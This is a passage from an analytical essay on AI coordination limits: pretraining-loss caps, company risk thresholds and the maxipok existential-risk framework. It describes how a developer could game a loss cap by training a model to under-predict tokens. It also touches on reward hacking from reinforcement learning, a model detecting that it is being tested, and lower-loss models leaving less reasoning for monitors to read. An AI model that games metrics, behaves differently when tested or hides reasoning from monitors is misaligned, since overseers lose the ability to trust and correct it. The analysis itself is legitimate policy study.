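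How much room they would need is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

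### Gaming the number

A company could also make its loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens.

An auditor would notice that, but a small distortion is enough. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test contain a z, and an honest model gives each of them a probability of 0.4. If the developer trains the model to give them 0.0001 instead, the loss on those tokens rises from 0.92 to 9.21, and the average loss on the test rises by 0.083. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.78, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's loss.

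Kaplan's point about incentives is harder to answer with audits. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by letting it get worse. The company would have to weaken its product or lie to score worse on a general index of ability. A company could also change what its loss measures without meaning to cheat, by adopting a new training method for good reasons, such as predicting several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues admit that in such cases it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

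Most thresholds require a company to limit its development to stay within them. If the threshold is based on training loss, the company could continue development and alter the measured loss instead.

### Whose scale?

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text and in their own units. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 0.237, and the company's best internal model scored 0.225. If each company applied a minimum loss of 0.70 to its own figures, Anthropic would have broken the limit with Claude 1.

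Part of any such difference comes from how a company splits text into tokens, as the researcher David Manheim objects in his LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company.

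The arithmetic is easy to correct. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* describes a method that multiplies the second company's loss by its own token count and divides by the first company's, which gives

0.72 × 1,250 / 1,000 = 0.90.

OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that an adjustment would be simple and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. He answered that a good-faith attempt at a common rule shouldn't leave the other side to explain why the rule must change to be fair. His worry is reasonable, since even ten cents of inequality spoiled coordination in the games with X and Y. A trusted third party could remove much of the problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and publishing the results.

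### Would an imperfect limit still help?

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections and support a limit anyway. They note that Pachocki himself had said that companies are hard to compare and that the limit does not capture progress outside pretraining. They argue that a limit on loss would still slow development somewhat, and that companies could amend the standard once they had one that worked. They expect other people to notice the worst attempts to game it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit.

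Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that companies would make but not use. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better algorithms. If someone stole those algorithms, or one company left the agreement, models could quickly reach about the level they would have reached without the cap. The group would therefore also like to restrict work on better pretraining algorithms, though outsiders would find that work much harder to observe than a loss figure.

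The argument for starting with a flawed limit works if the limit is merely incomplete. But Kaplan thinks this limit could make AI more dangerous, because companies that can't improve pretraining will train smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning. A mistake in the rewards can then teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want.

Kaplan's evidence is a set of automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores for misaligned behaviour were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. This is rather weak support, because it shows that models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Anthropic didn't test a small model with extra reinforcement learning, which is the case the argument is about. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2, which had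 the best score, was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Lower loss also carries a risk, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read.

Kaplan would track loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index measured after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators with employee-level access would check each company's figures. This would describe the danger better than loss alone, but companies would have to agree on several limits and on what to do when one measure looks alarming and another doesn't. The proposal to replace the 2 °C warming limit with a set of vital signs had the same weakness.

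A single limit on the index might be a reasonable compromise. The index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and a company can't easily lower a model's score. But models would have to be tested under the same conditions. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the public one.

The exchange supports premise 3 in one respect. Within two weeks of Pachocki's essay, another leading company had published its own figures on the same measure, and their critics were arguing about a specific number. The rule "slow down when the models become too dangerous" had never led to either. The evidence on premise 4 is less favorable to training loss, which ranked recent models in the wrong order.

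### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies have also set limits on what their models can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, agreed to state thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreement let each company choose its own thresholds.

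*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the frameworks that followed. Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI labels risky abilities High or Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. All three frameworks contained firm promises to halt or withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards, and named who would decide.

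Like the IDAIS red lines, the companies' definitions depend on matters of degree. In the 2025 versions, a model reached OpenAI's High level in biology if it gave novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat. It reached Anthropic's equivalent if it could "significantly" help someone with a basic technical education. Each company tested its own models and decided what counted as meaningful or significant help.

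Even so, the thresholds sometimes worked. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections instead of waiting for proof. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. The two rivals had written their rules separately, yet they responded similarly to the same danger within two months, which is modest evidence that a named category helps.

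### Changing the promise when the line is close

Companies also weakened other parts of their frameworks as their models approached the thresholds. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, removing the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders at the company. This change made the promised response easier to deliver without moving the threshold.

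OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, two months after reporting that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category and added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Mengesha reports that Anthropic's policy likewise allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

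There is a good argument for clauses that commit a company to hold back only as long as its rivals do. A company that stops alone may lose its position and barely reduce the danger, like a country that imposes sanctions alone, so a conditional promise is easier to keep. But each company then has to judge whether a rival's unreleased model has passed a threshold that the rival defined and tests for in private. If two companies both have the clause and each suspects the other of not holding back, both may drop their safeguards though neither had planned to.

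In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training a model whenever its safeguards fell short. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world might become less safe.

By then it had also become very hard to test one seemingly yes/no threshold, whether a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had this ability. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which outsiders could not repeat. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a colleague within three months.

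Anthropic did hold back later in the year, though no threshold required it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. So a company can act on a general judgement of the danger, but rivals could not have predicted the delay from any published rule, and they can't tell when Anthropic would do it again.

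For premise 3, these cases suggest that others can learn from a company's own threshold when the company will start to worry, but much less about what it will do. For premise 4, they suggest that the promise attached to the line was often a bigger problem than the line's position. Mengesha adds that companies dislike precise triggers because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A trigger that goes off too easily also makes the policy less credible.

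Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and governments would file plans in advance for set scenarios, including what would make them act and what they would do. In support, Mengesha cites the climate games with an unknown threshold and attributes their failure to players' doubt about what others would do. But on Barrett and Dannenberg's account, the players lacked an incentive to cooperate, and a registry would not have given them one.

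A penalty might hold companies to their promises. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act on their own triggers. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A company can still change its thresholds, but it must publish any important change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

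## Does the argument extend to existential catastrophe as a category?

People propose the strictest limits on AI because they fear a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Such a catastrophe is itself a category, so perhaps governments and companies could coordinate on avoiding it instead of arguing about compute or training loss.

### Naming an outcome and marking conduct

A category can name an outcome that everyone wants to avoid or conduct that triggers a response. "No gas" does both, since armies fear gas attacks and can retaliate for them. "Existential catastrophe" can only name an outcome, because after extinction nobody would be left to impose sanctions, and after a permanent takeover the people who wanted to respond would lack the power.

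Governments came to fear gas after the First World War and nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, but Bostrom points out that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors". He adds that we can't necessarily rely on norms and institutions that grew out of dealing with other dangers.

Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made existential risk shows how little there may be to observe. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because of what people knew at the time. Two governments watching it would have agreed that a bomb had gone off, but they might have disagreed about whether it had put humanity at risk. The harmless result wouldn't have settled the matter, because a test with a 1% risk of catastrophe would still end harmlessly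 99 times in 100.

Any response therefore has to be tied to earlier acts that others can see, such as testing a bomb or releasing a model. This is an inference from Bostrom's point about errors. Fear of extinction can give governments a reason to draw such lines, but it doesn't determine where the lines should go.

Premise 1, that the danger requires joint action, fits many existential risks. Bostrom calls reducing them a global public good, which markets may undersupply. But public goods often create a prisoners' dilemma rather than a coordination game. Suppose that each of ten countries would lose 1,000 if humanity died out, and that each can pay 3 to lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The payment is worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the country paying, so each prefers to let the others pay, even though all ten want to avoid extinction. If each country would lose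 5,000 instead, the payment would be worth 5 to the country paying, and each would pay without any agreement. Naming the outcome could help by persuading governments that they have more to lose than they thought.

### What the 2023 statement changed

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the next generation of AI systems. Sam Altman criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

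Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed the new statement. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including top executives of three leading AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

The March letter had called for a change in conduct, while the statement was deliberately limited to naming an outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because it would dilute the message, TechYes reports. The center also wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

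So people who disagreed about a limit could still agree on what they feared. But the statement also required much less of its signatories than a moratorium would have, and that alone might explain why more company leaders signed it.

The warning did give politicians something to cite. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited it in her State of the Union speech and called for a global panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). She might have proposed the panel anyway, and such a panel would assess the danger but not limit what anyone does.

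There is less sign of an effect on the companies, which kept building more powerful models. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, observes that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Signing the statement didn't stop them, though nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

The sanctions game suggests why. A company needs to be confident that its rivals will hold back, and knowing that they fear extinction gives it that confidence only if people with that fear usually hold back. The signatories have raced publicly since 2023, so their signatures may now reassure rivals less than they did at first. For premise 2, the statement supplied a shared belief about what to avoid without creating a shared expectation about when to act.

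### Maximising the chance of an OK outcome

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for people trying to do good impartially, and described it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion".

Maxipok sorts outcomes into two classes but ranks actions by probability, which is a matter of degree, so it doesn't set a threshold for action. Two governments that both accept the rule might put the risk from the same AI project at 0.1% and 3%. If they agreed to intervene whenever the risk passed 1%, they would face the same problem as the governments with private estimates of a death toll, and no trusted body could settle the probability by counting.

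Maxipok also gives little weight to disasters that humanity would survive, because under the rule they matter only as far as they change the chance of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says that neither a nuclear war between India and Pakistan nor a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be an existential risk, though he insists that calling a disaster "endurable" doesn't make it acceptable.

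In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that this favours reducing existential risk over everything else that might affect that potential. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi take the objection further in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argue that maxipok makes sense only if almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or extremely good, and they consider three reasons to believe that futures divide this way.

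One argument for treating existential catastrophe as a sharp category is that any society good enough to achieve, say, 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and that most decent futures would come close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit to how bad a future can be, so futures could still range from slightly bad to horrific.

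The remaining possibility is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it have much value. They are agnostic about this, but they think futures of intermediate value would still be possible, because different groups might control different parts of space. If the groups that put their resources to the best use held 30% of the total, the future would have about 30% of its potential value.

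They also think that values, institutions or shares of power are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that we have more room to improve the value of the future if we survive than to improve our chance of surviving. If the chance of survival is 90% and a surviving future would on average have 30% of its potential value, the expected value is 27% of that potential. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 30%, while raising the average value to 40% would raise it to 36%.

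MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This category also has an arbitrary threshold. The choice of number does little harm when one person sets priorities, but it would matter if several governments had to agree on which events qualified.

Several people replied to *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might adopt. The commenter added that the paper doesn't show that people who tried to improve the future in other ways would do better. The same commenter defended a weaker claim, that most changes with a predictable, lasting effect would leave the future less than 10% as good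 and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another suggested that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, and it would be hard to influence anything except whether humanity got that far.

The reply most relevant to coordination is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This doesn't contradict MacAskill and Assadi, who are asking what would be best. Even if Maxipok is the wrong principle for an impartial altruist, it could still be the most that rival governments can agree on.

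Whether that makes it worth using depends on premise 4. Suppose, using invented figures, that the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and that the risk of extinction is 10%. If governments try to coordinate on the value of the whole future, they have a 20% chance of agreeing and removing the risk, so the expected value is 92. If they coordinate only on avoiding extinction, their chance of success is 60%, and humanity's chance of survival is 96%. The narrower aim is then better if neglecting everything else reduces the value of the surviving future by less than about 4%. In MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government that prevents bioterrorism, the loss was 5%.

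### Three places to draw the boundary

The commenter who thought maxipok easier to coordinate on wrote that it doesn't "seem" to commit anyone to a particular future. The hedge is important because existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Two rival governments might each believe that permanent rule by the other would ruin humanity's potential. How much they can agree on depends on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

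| Boundary | Does it stand out? | When would people know? | What must they agree on first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Never, since nobody would be left | Who counts as humanity |
| Permanent loss of human control | Partly | Perhaps long afterwards, or never | How much control, and whose |
| A future worth less than 10% of its potential | No | Never with confidence | What makes a future good |

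Extinction is a natural boundary, and governments can want to avoid it without sharing a moral theory. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be bad from an impartial point of view, but a government still has reason to prevent it because it has its own citizens to protect.

Philosophers have improved the definition of existential catastrophe in ways that make the category less obvious. If "humanity" includes whatever intelligent life descends from us or from our machines, an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation might not have caused extinction. MacAskill and Assadi observe that someone who cared only about the survival of human-originating civilisation would have no reason to work on AI alignment. The death of every human being is a cruder boundary, but almost anyone would recognise it, while the refined version works as a focal point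 only among specialists.

The cruder boundary leaves out some terrible futures. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an AI that takes all power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves our species as we have conserved giant pandas.

A boundary at permanent loss of control includes the panda case. It also appeals to governments' self-interest, since few of them want to hand power to a machine. But control varies by degree, and calling its loss permanent requires a prediction. Greaves thinks a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown should still count as an existential catastrophe. Cases where the chance is 10% or 30% are harder to classify.

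People might not know that they had lost control. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else goes on hoping and organising resistance. She uses the case to ask whether discovering the truth would itself be a catastrophe, but it also shows that outsiders can't use such a boundary to decide when to act.

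"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. If one government used AI to rule the world permanently, humans would still be in charge, though most would have no say. A government that hoped to rule this way could accept the boundary without giving up anything.

An existential catastrophe can be defined as an outcome that achieves less than some fraction of the value of the best possible future. Suppose that the cutoff is 10%, that people have settled 1,000 worlds, and that the best possible future would have a good society on every one. In one future, 101 of the worlds have good societies and the rest contain nothing of value. In another, 99 do. The two futures differ only in what happened on two worlds, but the first is an OK outcome and the second is an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, a change from 99 good worlds to 101 would count as a complete success, and a change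 from 101 to 900 would count as no gain.

No government could expect another to choose 100 worlds over 90 or 150. Greaves calls the fraction "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and thinks a loss of either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold. She considers this desirable because the concept itself is vague. The vagueness does little harm to a philosopher classifying examples, but governments that have to act together need more precision.

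They would also disagree about which societies are good. One might count 30 good worlds where another counted 300, because they have different views on religion or liberty. No official count could settle this disagreement the way a published death toll can settle a dispute about numbers. The 2 °C limit was arbitrary too, but governments could measure temperature.

The cutoff would matter much less if MacAskill and Assadi were wrong and almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. Few futures would fall between, say, 5% and 80%, so governments with very rough estimates would still sort most futures the same way. This is an inference from the model of private estimates.

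### Deciding by a scale, coordinating by a category

A government might try to combine the two approaches by using a graded measure to decide which lines are worth supporting, then keeping to those lines in public without recalculating every time. Defending maxipok as a rule of thumb is close to this, because it means judging the rule by its results and not by whether it is always right. The answers here about whether other actors could trust such a government are inferences from the models of coordination and commitment.

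A government's partners may suspect that it is still calculating in private whether to cross the line. If there is a 5% chance each year that it will conclude that crossing is worthwhile, a partner that needs to be two-thirds sure of its restraint can rely on it for one year but not for ten, because the chance that it will hold back for ten years running is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The partner might therefore agree to pause a project for a year but refuse to dismantle something that would take ten years to rebuild. Similarly, if ten governments each independently have a 5% chance of deciding to cross in a single year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

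Still, an actor that calculates can be reliable if it counts the value of the line itself, as President Johnson did with the record of nuclear non-use. A government that considers only the immediate effects of each case will cross the line much more often. Partners can't see which calculation a government makes, but they get some evidence when it keeps to a line it would plainly have gained by crossing.

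An actor that weighs the whole human future may cross a red line to prevent the same catastrophe the line is meant to prevent, and penalties may not deter it. If it believes that crossing the line would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it could expect to save about eight million of the people alive today, before counting later generations. Few fines or trade restrictions could outweigh that.

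A milder version of the problem arose when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. The company may have had good reasons, but other companies could see that its promise had depended on its own view of the overall risk.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* feared that abandoning maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", decisive steps that one actor takes to shape the future. But maxipok can also lead an actor to take such steps, if the actor is sure enough that acting alone would make catastrophe less likely.

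Actors could reduce the problem by recalculating together at fixed times. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should include reauthorisation clauses, so that early decisions about, for example, space resources don't become permanent by default. A treaty on dangerous technology could include one too, with the parties reviewing their risk estimates every five years and keeping to the line between reviews. If the chance of a breach is 5% a year, a partner can be 77% sure that the line will hold for all five years, which is above two-thirds. But as a review approaches, each party has a reason to prepare for the treaty to end, and the others may mistake those preparations for a breach.
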